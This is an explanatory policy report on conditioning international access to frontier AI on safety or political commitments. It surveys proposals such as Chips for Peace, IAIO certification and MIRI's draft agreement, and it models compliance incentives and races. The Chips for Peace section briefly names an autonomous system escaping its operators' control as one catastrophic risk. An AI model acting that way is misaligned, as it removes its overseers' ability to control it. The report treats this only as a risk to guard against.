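# Conditional access to powerful AI: who gets it, how the conditions could be enforced, and the case for equal access

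## What does it mean to make access to AI conditional?

Conditional access to AI means that the state or company controlling an AI technology supplies it only to governments, firms or individual users who join an agreement, keep its rules, or both. The supplier may offer chips, time in a data centre, a finished model or a share of the money made from models. Recipients who break the terms can lose access.

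Suppose a Danish hospital runs its patient administration on an American company's AI model, and the US government bars people in Denmark from using the model because of a dispute that does not involve the hospital. The company controls the computers the model runs on, so the service stops. After a US order in June 2026 led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Dagens pointed out in *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* that a hospital could not easily replace an advanced model overnight. Public services are moving towards this kind of reliance on AI. The Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million public-sector working hours by 2035, the equivalent of about 30,000 full-time jobs.

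Under a conditional offer, a country's access to the technology depends on its own conduct, which can give its government a reason to change its policy. A plain export ban and unconditional aid provide no such reason, because the country is denied or given the technology whatever it does. A ban may still slow a rival, and aid may still relieve poverty.

In practice the categories overlap. A ban with licences and exemptions works as a conditional offer for anyone who can qualify. A supplier can also turn a ban into an offer. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes how a leading AI state could restrict technology that ordinary trade would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Whether a country gains from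 such a deal depends on what it would have had if the supplier had never imposed the restriction.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that models considered frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

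Developers train a model on huge amounts of data, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs become useful. Some of the largest known collections of training text hold the equivalent of roughly 128 million books. The adjusted numbers, called model weights, are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model without the developer.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train models and suppliers use to run them. It is expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimate that compute cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the production of the lithography machines that chip factories need. A state with authority over one of those companies can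 impose conditions on buyers worldwide.

Most people use frontier models through hosted access, in which the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send it requests over the internet. A person can do this in an application such as ChatGPT. A hospital's own software would use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The supplier can cut off access through either one. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download.

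### What there is to share

Benefit sharing is the wider term for deliberate efforts to extend international access to AI's economic and social benefits, with or without conditions. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a supplier could share: the inputs to AI systems, the systems themselves, and the money they bring in.

The inputs, or development resources, are compute, technical talent, data and knowledge of training methods. With them, a country can build its own models or adapt existing ones, for instance to languages that the leading developers serve badly. States could set up a common pool of compute, much as they pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or a government could subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries. Each resource is of little use without the others, since chips sit idle if nobody has the skill or data to use them. Sharing resources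 also equips a possible competitor, which leading states have been reluctant to do.

Sharing a finished AI system, whether as an application, an API or a copy of the weights, spares the recipient the cost of developing one. Many people still cannot afford access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Subsidies, lower regional prices and export loans could make access more affordable, but about a third of the world's population would gain little directly because they lack a reliable internet connection.

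Financial proceeds are the most flexible of the three because recipients can spend the money on AI or anything else. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a fixed fraction of the world's economic output. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase their aid budgets, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Recipients have grounds to doubt such promises, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid in 2023. Receiving money also gives a country no say in how companies build AI.

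A supplier can attach conditions to any form of access to AI, and its motive largely determines whether it will. Dennis and colleagues find that some advocates of sharing AI want faster growth in poorer countries, others want those countries to control their own technology, and a third group, mostly in the leading AI states, wants to gain partners or get other countries to follow safety standards. Conditions are how the third group pursues its aim. They can undermine the second group's aim, because a country that accepts outside controls in order to receive AI gives up some of the independence that sharing was supposed to provide.

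### What a supplier can withhold and what it can take back

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep it from people who do not qualify for it. A toll road is excludable, for example, but street lighting is not. Conditional access requires an excludable good, because a government that will get the model anyway has no reason to accept inspections in exchange. A hosted frontier model is excludable, but a model whose weights have been published is not. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

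Excludability also depends on other suppliers. If a second company sells an equally good model without any rules, the first company can still refuse a customer, but the refusal does the customer little harm. A country's outside option is what it can get without joining a scheme, and the better that option is, the less reason the country has to join. There are also some goods that a supplier doesn't want to withhold. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with China because a collision in orbit would hurt both countries. AI tools that stop cyberattacks from spreading or detect epidemics early may be similar, since cutting off access to them as a punishment would also hurt the supplier.

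A supplier can refuse to deliver something more easily than it can take it back. The table is ordered from what a supplier can recover most easily to what it cannot recover at all.

| What the supplier has provided | What it can do after a breach | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Close the account | Text, code and other output already received |
| Cloud compute | End the rental | Any model trained there and copied out |
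| Exported chips | Refuse new chips, repairs and software updates | Working chips, until they fail or fall behind |
| Money already paid | Stop the next instalment | Whatever the money bought |
| Copied weights | Withhold later versions | A model to run, alter and pass on |

Hosted access can end very fast. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 order, NDTV reported in *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Cloud compute is nearly as flexible, and a provider can scale it down as well as end it. Chips sit on another state's territory, so a supplier would need that state's help to get them back. Engineers may eventually build controls into chips that let a supplier restrict them after delivery, which would move chips up the table, but Dennis and colleagues judge that the idea still needs substantial research. Money ranks below chips because a chip's owner still needs support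 and replacements, while a recipient can spend cash without further help from the donor. Weights come last because copying them costs almost nothing, and a member that gives them away still has the model, which isn't true of chips.

The order matters because a supplier can threaten to withdraw only what it still controls. If it hosts the model, it can provide access first and check compliance afterwards, because it can still cut off the service. If it hands over the weights, it has to be satisfied beforehand that the conditions are met. Chips and money fall in between, since the supplier can send chips in small batches or pay money year by year, and decide each time whether to continue. Technical progress also helps the supplier, because last year's chips and weights lose much of their commercial value as better ones appear. However, a model that could help someone build a weapon keeps that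 ability as it ages.

Suppliers have reason to offer an account that they can close, but recipients have reason to ask for chips, money or weights instead. Depending on access that can be withdrawn in an afternoon is risky for a hospital, and a country that reorganises its public services around such access gives the supplier leverage over it. Dennis and colleagues warn that an arrangement could start on favourable terms and become coercive once the recipient depends on the service and the supplier state can threaten to revoke it.

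### Who must meet which condition

A government can meet some conditions before access begins, by signing an agreement, passing a law or setting up a regulator. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could receive AI technology or computing resources in return for taking part in an international governance body, and that joining might require stricter domestic regulation or limits on military AI. Other conditions last as long as the access does, so the member must keep following the rules and somebody must keep checking that it does.

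Conditions of political alignment require a government to take the supplier's side. The supplier may want diplomatic support, votes in international bodies or a refusal to buy a rival's equipment, and it may never write the demand down. Inspectors can establish whether a data centre trained a forbidden model, but they have no similar test for political alignment. The supplier alone therefore decides whether the member has met the condition, and it can change its mind after an election in either country. The types of condition also overlap. A rule against reselling chips to the supplier's main rival may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it also makes the member take a side in the rivalry.

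Who has to satisfy the condition matters just as much. A treaty binds states, while a licence or contract binds firms. Anthropic, for example, limited its Mythos 5 model to about 50 organisations in a "trusted access program" for cybersecurity work, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Conditions on individuals usually depend on where they live or their nationality. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refused their hosted services to users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The order of June 2026 used nationality instead and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

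A condition on individuals requires the supplier to know who its users are. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. A condition based on residence is easier to apply because an internet connection gives a user's rough location, but the user can disguise it with a virtual private network.

Whether the conditions apply to states, firms or individuals also determines who can fix a failure to meet them. A government can amend its law, and a firm can improve its security. But a Danish hospital that obeys every rule for hospitals can still lose access to the model if the unmet condition is one that only the Danish government can meet.

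### From offer to readmission

The six stages of a complete scheme are an offer, entry, checking, a finding of breach, withdrawal and readmission. For example, a supplier state might promise hosted access to a frontier model and a yearly shipment of chips to any country that agrees not to train very large models without safety tests. Dennis and colleagues mention a similar bargain, modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. The offer has to state what members receive, for how long, and what would make them lose it. To enter, a government signs the agreement, adopts the necessary laws and perhaps obtains a certificate from an international body. A cautious supplier would then open the hosted accounts but hold back the chips until the new member has a record of compliance.

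Ho and colleagues describe several ways to check compliance. The lightest is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stricter option is for an outside body to review whether a country has adopted and enforces the right regulations, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The strictest is for inspectors to visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Stricter checks catch more violations, but fewer states will agree to them.

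If the checks turn up a large training run that the member never reported, someone still has to decide whether this amounts to a breach or a clerical error. A supplier that decides alone can act the same day, but it is a party to the dispute it is judging. A standing body would be slower, but other members would have more reason to believe its decision.

The supplier can withdraw access in stages. It can delay the next shipment of chips, then reduce the hosted service, then close it, and it can give hospitals longer notice than it gives the laboratory that broke the rule. Ho and colleagues add a penalty that doesn't require stopping any deliveries: other states could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, as they already close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the aviation body hasn't certified.

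A conditional access scheme should include terms for readmission, which are easy to leave out. An expelled country that can never return gains nothing by correcting the fault, and for that country the scheme becomes a plain export ban. The terms should therefore specify what the country must repair, who confirms the repair and which goods it regains first. Access can be restored in part. Two weeks after the June 2026 order, the US government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers while the more widely used Fable 5 stayed blocked, as TechTarget reported in *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*.

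## Which conditional-access schemes have been proposed?

Since 2023, researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed eight arrangements that would affect who gets advanced AI and on what terms. None is in force. Only two, Chips for Peace and a plan to certify whole countries, describe the full arrangement, from what is offered to the penalty for breaking the terms. The other six leave out large parts of the arrangement, and two of those six mainly limit the building of AI.

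### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of AI hardware to found an agreement that most other states could join. Each member would commit to safety regulation, benefit sharing and nonproliferation.

The safety commitment would require members to apply common standards to every frontier system developed or used on their territory. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or an autonomous system escaping its operators' control. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Models without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement, and each government could regulate them as it liked. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, so most AI work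 would be unaffected.

Benefit sharing obliges the states that gain most from frontier AI to pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in poorer regions. O'Keefe's list includes subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building local expertise, and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they receive. Many poorer countries feel that the International Atomic Energy Agency's sharing programmes fell short of what was promised, and China may offer these countries technology with fewer conditions.

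The nonproliferation commitment would require members to stop non-members from building, buying or stealing high-risk models. Members would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls. These controls could expand from chips and chipmaking equipment to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe compares the early form of the agreement to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He also suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

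These commitments support one another. Safety rules burden a member's AI industry, and the shared benefits compensate for that. Without the export controls, a country could decline to join, build the models that members had agreed not to build, and attract companies that wanted looser rules.

The plan relies on the chip supply chain for leverage. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the chain's value, and the Taiwanese company TSMC alone made 90 percent of advanced AI chips. A country that the allies refused to supply would have had great trouble building a frontier model.

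A central organisation would publish the safety standards, but members would have to write them into their own laws. O'Keefe thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to let an international regulator control those industries directly. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The most influential states would also use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct failures. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe does not settle who would vote on expulsion or how an expelled state could return.

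O'Keefe warns that a state could join, collect its share of the assets and leave with them. If those assets included chips and model weights, the agreement would have helped create the kind of outsider it was meant to prevent. Hosted access carries less of this risk but gives the recipient less independence. O'Keefe thinks the whole plan may depend on finding benefits that strengthen recipients and still leave the agreement intact if one of them defects. He leaves the design of those benefits to later work.

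O'Keefe also leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join. He believes that promoting democratic uses of AI should be a core American goal, but a catastrophe would cross political boundaries, and China had shown some willingness to cooperate on preventing one. China was also trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, he writes, the agreement would be seriously weakened unless China were a member. An excluded China would have its own advanced chips and could supply them to countries that the coalition had refused.

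The plan also assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them in good faith. A government building its own frontier system for security reasons would have to regulate itself, and governments might be lenient with a company they saw as a national champion. O'Keefe acknowledges both problems and concedes that nobody yet knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost or who would fund the organisation.

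### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the main reward is trade. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, usually countries, that meet minimum standards of AI oversight. The scheme covers civilian AI, defined as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

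The IAIO would certify countries instead of companies partly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models and take that knowledge home. Trager and colleagues therefore have national regulators supervise companies and the IAIO assess the regulators. The IAIO would certify only countries that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. FATF similarly assesses how effective a country's measures against money laundering are.

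The report sketches a law that might require developers to get a licence before training or releasing any model that takes more than a certain amount of computation to train, for example 10^24 operations. Regulators would have to revise this threshold as training methods became more efficient. Companies training large models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 specialised chips, would need a licence too. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and they would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. A developer that avoided the regulator would then have trouble finding a legal place to train its model.

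Certified countries would enforce the scheme at their borders by refusing AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified jurisdiction. If a Brazilian company built a medical scanner around a model trained in an uncertified country, certified countries would refuse the scanner even if Brazil had a certificate. The company would therefore have a reason to choose a different model. Software is harder to stop at a border than a scanner, and Trager and colleagues expect that controls would have to develop further to cover it.

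Certified countries could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. Export-control groups in other fields have a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a refused buyer from going to another member, and an AI group could adopt the same policy. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving sensitive exports, because exporting states already consider other factors. This weakens the incentive to seek certification, since a country would have to take on the burden of regulation just to become eligible.

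International penalties often fail because punishing a country burdens whoever does it, and each state would prefer that another take on the burden. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a requirement for certification. Each member would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law, and a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. This requirement would make the agreement harder to launch. The agreement could also unravel if a few large markets left, since the remaining members would be giving up more trade for a less valuable certificate.

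Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, while their own courts and regulators imposed the penalties. This would spare them the cost of building a technical agency. The report also proposes that the IAIO or a separate body share safe AI technology, but it puts much less weight on this than O'Keefe does. A country that buys AI products but doesn't sell them would lose little if an import ban shut it out of foreign markets, so whether it joined would depend mostly on the export controls and on what the sharing body offered.

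It is also hard to decide who should control the IAIO. The countries with the most advanced AI may stay out unless they have extra influence, while others will be wary of rules written by the countries they would have to buy from. Trager and colleagues suggest a board that includes other countries but reserves some seats for the leading AI states of the day, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for leading nuclear states. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more, so Trager and colleagues consider placing the IAIO outside the United Nations. Powerful states might also make their own assessments of other countries, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for air safety. If exporters relied on those assessments instead, an IAIO certificate would lose much of its value.

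Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a country could keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no civilian company could get a licence for. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because private companies do most frontier development, and because they expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. They also expect agreement on military AI to take longer, and think a civilian scheme could test methods that a later military agreement might use.

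### Chips or models as the reward

Under Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2025), an international agency would certify how states regulate frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This is simpler than the import rules of the IAIO scheme, because customs officers would have to control a physical product made by very few companies. But it would have less effect on a country that already has enough chips or can make its own.

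Belfield combines the agreement with a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models. Chips for Peace and the IAIO both let a member's own companies build frontier models if they follow the rules. If most frontier training took place in the joint project, certified countries outside it would have chips to run AI and train smaller models, but would depend on the project for the most capable models.

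In 2023, Ho and colleagues described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them. Countries would be rewarded with finished models, so they would not need their own developers. Sharing models this way could also reduce dependence on a single supplier state. The partnership would have to decide which models were too dangerous to distribute and which governments could not be trusted with them, so it would need to set entry conditions or have a separate body set them.

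### Agreements that limit development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which uses "conditional" in a different sense. Its main rule would put developers under strict oversight when they train very large models, above a set amount of computation, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The condition therefore decides whether a developer may continue, rather than whether a country receives the technology, as in an access scheme. A supplier could combine the two by selling chips only to countries that join the treaty, but a state could also sign it without being offered AI in return.

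The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, goes further. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement to stop anyone from building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead it. Parties would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

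A party mainly receives the assurance that others are holding back too. It keeps existing AI applications that are considered safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some useful capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

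MIRI's draft agreement would allow its parties to act against dangerous AI projects in any country, whether or not it has signed, because a single country outside the agreement could build what everyone else had given up. Trade restrictions and sanctions would normally come first, with sabotage or force against AI hardware as a last resort. A government that refused to sign would still have to obey the central prohibition, whereas one that turned down Chips for Peace would lose access to technology.

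### Access in return for support

Strategic benefit sharing is a looser idea, in which the US government would use the gains from AI to obtain specific commitments from other governments. It could offer money, monitored access to advanced models, military protection or a role in testing American systems. In return, an ally might prevent weaponised AI from spreading beyond its territory, or a rival might stop a dangerous project. The aim could be a wider coalition for safe development, or a secure American lead that gave developers time for safety work.

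Conditional access can offer a country benefits, such as a subsidy or a monitored account, which leave the balance between two countries roughly as it was, or power, such as a copy of the best model's weights or a veto over how the United States uses that model, which changes the balance. A government might limit a minor AI programme in return for money, but a major power asked to abandon its own frontier programme would probably want a share of control. Otherwise it could stop work and fall far behind the United States, with no way to make Washington keep its promises. The parties could reduce this risk by moving in small, reversible steps or by leaving valuable assets with a third party as a deposit. But a country whose AI gave it an overwhelming military and economic advantage might be able to ignore the loss of any deposit.

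Payments of this kind can also backfire, because governments that expect a reward for slowing down have a reason to speed up first and increase their bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing designed around American interests could concentrate power further in the United States and China and do little for the rest of the world. A poor country with no frontier programme and no part in the chip supply chain has few concessions that Washington would want to buy. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) fear that current AI development could exclude billions of people in such countries from its benefits.

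Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an explicitly political bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually become so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. He too compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. Because the coalition is asking for political support, a country could have perfect AI safety laws and still fail his condition. The essay doesn't name an independent judge of whether a country has given enough support.

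Amodei still proposed a coalition of democracies in 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, as a plan for like-minded democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

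None of these steps offers AI's benefits in return for political support. The approach to China has changed. In 2024 the coalition was supposed to isolate its adversaries until they accepted its terms, but in the third step democratic governments negotiate with them about shared limits. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The essay also calls for chip controls and tighter security to widen the American lead. China would therefore get restraint in return for its own, but it would still be unable to buy the best chips.

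That combination may be hard to negotiate. A policy adviser argued in a Straits Times letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The American government is not persuaded either. Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Trump opposed calls to slow down because he did not want to lose the lead over China.

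### Where the proposals disagree

Who should belong depends on what the agreement is supposed to prevent. If the danger is an uncontrollable model or an engineered pandemic, every country able to cause one needs to be included, even those the founders distrust. MIRI's draft follows this reasoning. If the danger is that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate others, giving that government chips and models increases that danger, which is why Amodei's coalition withholds them. Trager and colleagues would let any jurisdiction qualify but might begin with a small group. They think a group able to go ahead alone could make the remaining countries more willing to agree. However, the founders would write the first rules, which might suit their own industries better than those of countries that join later.

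Proposals also differ on whether to demand safe conduct or political support. Safety rules are easier to defend to a country that distrusts the United States, because it can comply without changing its alliances. But they don't address one of Amodei's concerns, which is that a government could license its laboratories, pass every inspection and then use its well-tested models to monitor and suppress its own citizens. A condition about democracy addresses that problem directly, but it also gives the coalition an easy pretext for punishing a government that has only voted against it at the United Nations.

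The two kinds of condition may be hard to separate in practice. O'Keefe's conditions are about safety, yet he also recommends benefit sharing as an attractive alternative to China's development programmes. Under the IAIO plan, the certificate depends on regulation, but each exporting state can still refuse a sale for its own reasons. A scheme could therefore have neutral rules for membership and political rules for chip sales. Exporting states would have to give up some of that discretion before certified states could rely on being able to buy chips.

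The proposals differ most on whether members may build frontier models themselves. O'Keefe would allow it under supervision, as would Trager and colleagues. Belfield would have allies build jointly. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, adversaries would give up competing, and MIRI's draft would bar everyone from building models above a certain size. Having many builders lets countries keep some independence, but it gives inspectors more laboratories to watch and thieves more copies of dangerous weights to steal. A single builder is easier to inspect, but every other country then depends on its goodwill. Subsidised accounts would be poor compensation for giving up a national frontier programme, because the builder could close them. A country that gives up its programme therefore has reason to insist on a vote over what the builder develops and who may use it.

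The table compares the eight proposals.

| Proposal | Offer | To whom | Conditions | Judge of compliance | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Chips, model access, local support, cash | Most willing states; limit to democracies undecided | Safety regulation, benefit sharing, nonproliferation | Central body, other members, powerful states | Possible expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
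| IAIO certification | Access to AI markets; eligibility for chips and models | Any jurisdiction that meets the standards | Adequate law and enforcement; possibly trade limits on uncertified states | IAIO | Loss of certificate and of free trade in AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | States with certified regulation | Oversight of frontier AI | International agency | No imports of advanced chips |
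| Frontier AI Collaborative | Finished models | Participating countries | Not settled | The partnership or a separate body | Not settled |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Shared safety oversight; access is not the central offer | Signatory states | Audits of very large training projects | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development if risks are unacceptable |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Restraint by others; continued use of safe existing AI | All states, led by the United States and China | Limits on training, chips and research | Parties, through joint verification | Sanctions, with force as a last resort; non-parties also exposed |
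| Strategic benefit sharing | Money, monitored models, protection, a voice in decisions | Allies and possibly rivals | Whatever each deal specifies | International body or the parties themselves | Agreed penalties, such as loss of access or a deposit |
| Amodei's 2024 coalition | AI's benefits | A growing group of countries | Support for the coalition's democratic strategy | The coalition, by implication | Not stated; presumably loss of the benefits |

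## When would an offer of access change what a country does?

Supporters of conditional access expect it to make up for the burden of following safety rules and to give countries that rely on it something to lose by breaking them. They also expect a government that can use another country's frontier models to have less reason to build its own. They expect some shared tools, such as AI that helps stop cyberattacks, to protect the supplier too.

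Countries may need an incentive to follow safety rules because the rules create a collective action problem. They protect everyone, including countries that ignore them, but the burden falls on those that comply. Dennis and colleagues point out that a government may stay out of an agreement, or try to get around it, if it expects the rules to hold back its AI industry. Access to powerful AI can serve as an incentive because it can be reserved for members, but whether the offer changes a government's decision depends on what alternatives that government has.

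### Joining, and then keeping the rules

Let A be the value of access in a year, C the cost of complying with the rules, and O the value of the outside option. A country gains by joining if the value of access minus the cost of compliance exceeds its outside option:

A − C > O

The amount by which it gains, S = A − C − O, is its surplus from membership.

Suppose that, for an invented country, access is worth 10 units a year, compliance costs 3 and the outside option is worth 6. Joining yields a net 7, a surplus of 1 over the outside option, so the country joins. If a rival supplier then improves its models and the outside option rises to 8, the country is better off outside, even though access is still worth 10.

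A country that has joined must still decide whether to obey. Let G be its gain from a year's cheating, p the chance that inspectors catch it, and T the number of years for which the supplier would then exclude it. The country keeps the rules if its expected loss from exclusion exceeds its gain from cheating:

p × T × S > G

Suppose that a year of cheating gains the country the 3 units it would lose by complying, and that inspectors catch the cheating half the time. If the country's outside option is worth 6, exclusion reduces what it gets from 7 units a year to 6. The expected loss is half a unit for each year of exclusion, so the threat deters cheating only if exclusion lasts more than six years. If the outside option is worth 2, the country loses 5 units for each year it is excluded, and any exclusion longer than 1.2 years is enough to deter cheating.

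| Outside option | Surplus from joining | Does the country join? | Exclusion needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | No | Not applicable |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | More than 6 years |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | More than 2 years |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | More than 1.2 years |

Access is worth 10 units in every row, but an excluded country loses only the difference between that and the value of its alternative. A supplier that thinks it is threatening to take away 10 units may therefore be threatening to take away only 1.

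Better inspection only partly makes up for a small surplus. Even if inspectors caught every violation, it would take more than three years of exclusion to deter a country with an outside option of 6. Long exclusions deter less than their length suggests, because governments care less about distant losses. A government that gives each year four-fifths of the weight of the year before would treat permanent exclusion as a loss of only four years' surplus. At even odds of detection, no period of exclusion would deter that government if its outside option were 6, but two years would be enough if its outside option were 2.

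The outside option also limits how strict the rules can be. If it is worth 6 units a year, the country would accept rules that make it give up as much as 4 units a year, and if it is worth 2, as much as 8. But the country might sign without intending to comply. Suppose its outside option is worth 2 and the rules make it give up 7. Joining still leaves a surplus of 1, but cheating now saves 7 units, while an even chance of being caught and excluded for six years carries an expected loss of only 3. If a supplier sets the strictest rules that countries will sign, many may therefore sign and then not comply.

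### How a supplier can increase the surplus

A supplier can make access more valuable to a country, make the conditions easier to meet, or make the country's alternatives worse. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use such offers, lists ways to adjust the value of access. The supplier could offer specialised models for healthcare instead of general ones, limit how fast a model runs, or share models one to three generations behind its best. An older model gives a country a reason to join only while it is better than what the country can get elsewhere.

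A discount could also make access much more valuable in poorer countries. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading Anthropic model through its API cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly. If a country could soon afford the model anyway, a discount would give it little reason to accept years of inspections.

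Making the outside option worse increases the supplier's leverage without giving the country anything. If the supplier persuades its competitors to stop serving the country, and the outside option falls from 6 to 2, the country still receives 7 from membership but loses five times as much from exclusion. A government that expects this has reason to keep a second supplier or support its own developers, even at some expense. It must also consider that the supplier may break its promise. With an outside option of 6, a one-in-ten chance of receiving nothing after paying for compliance eliminates the surplus.

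Defensive tools are a poor reward for compliance because withdrawing them would also hurt the supplier. A supplier that wants the protection these tools provide would do better to share them without conditions and reward compliance with other goods.

The effect of the offer also depends on a country's own ability to develop AI. A country with no AI developers may join readily because the rules would restrict little of what it does, but then its membership changes little. A country that could build dangerous systems, but only at great expense, is a better candidate because access can replace a programme it has not yet paid for. A state close to the frontier can refuse and keep racing, and the value of doing so depends on how far behind it is.

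### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a race between two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery with immediate economic or military benefits, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which ends the race and, in every later period, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the other state.

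The states can avoid a race through a bargain. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery. This keeps the gap between them the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, cooperation ends permanently and each state does whatever research suits it.

Both can gain from this. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying to develop it. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader tries new designs and it shares only those it has tested.

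The bargain may work only when the laggard is a moderate distance behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They see it in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they think the nuclear powers agreed to share civilian technology because several other states could soon have built a bomb.

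The required gap depends on the value of ordinary AI advances. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research without being offered anything. If they are worth somewhat more, it keeps researching unless the leader shares technology, which the leader may do simply to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. The Goldilocks effect can appear at still higher values, where a distant laggard would keep researching but poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

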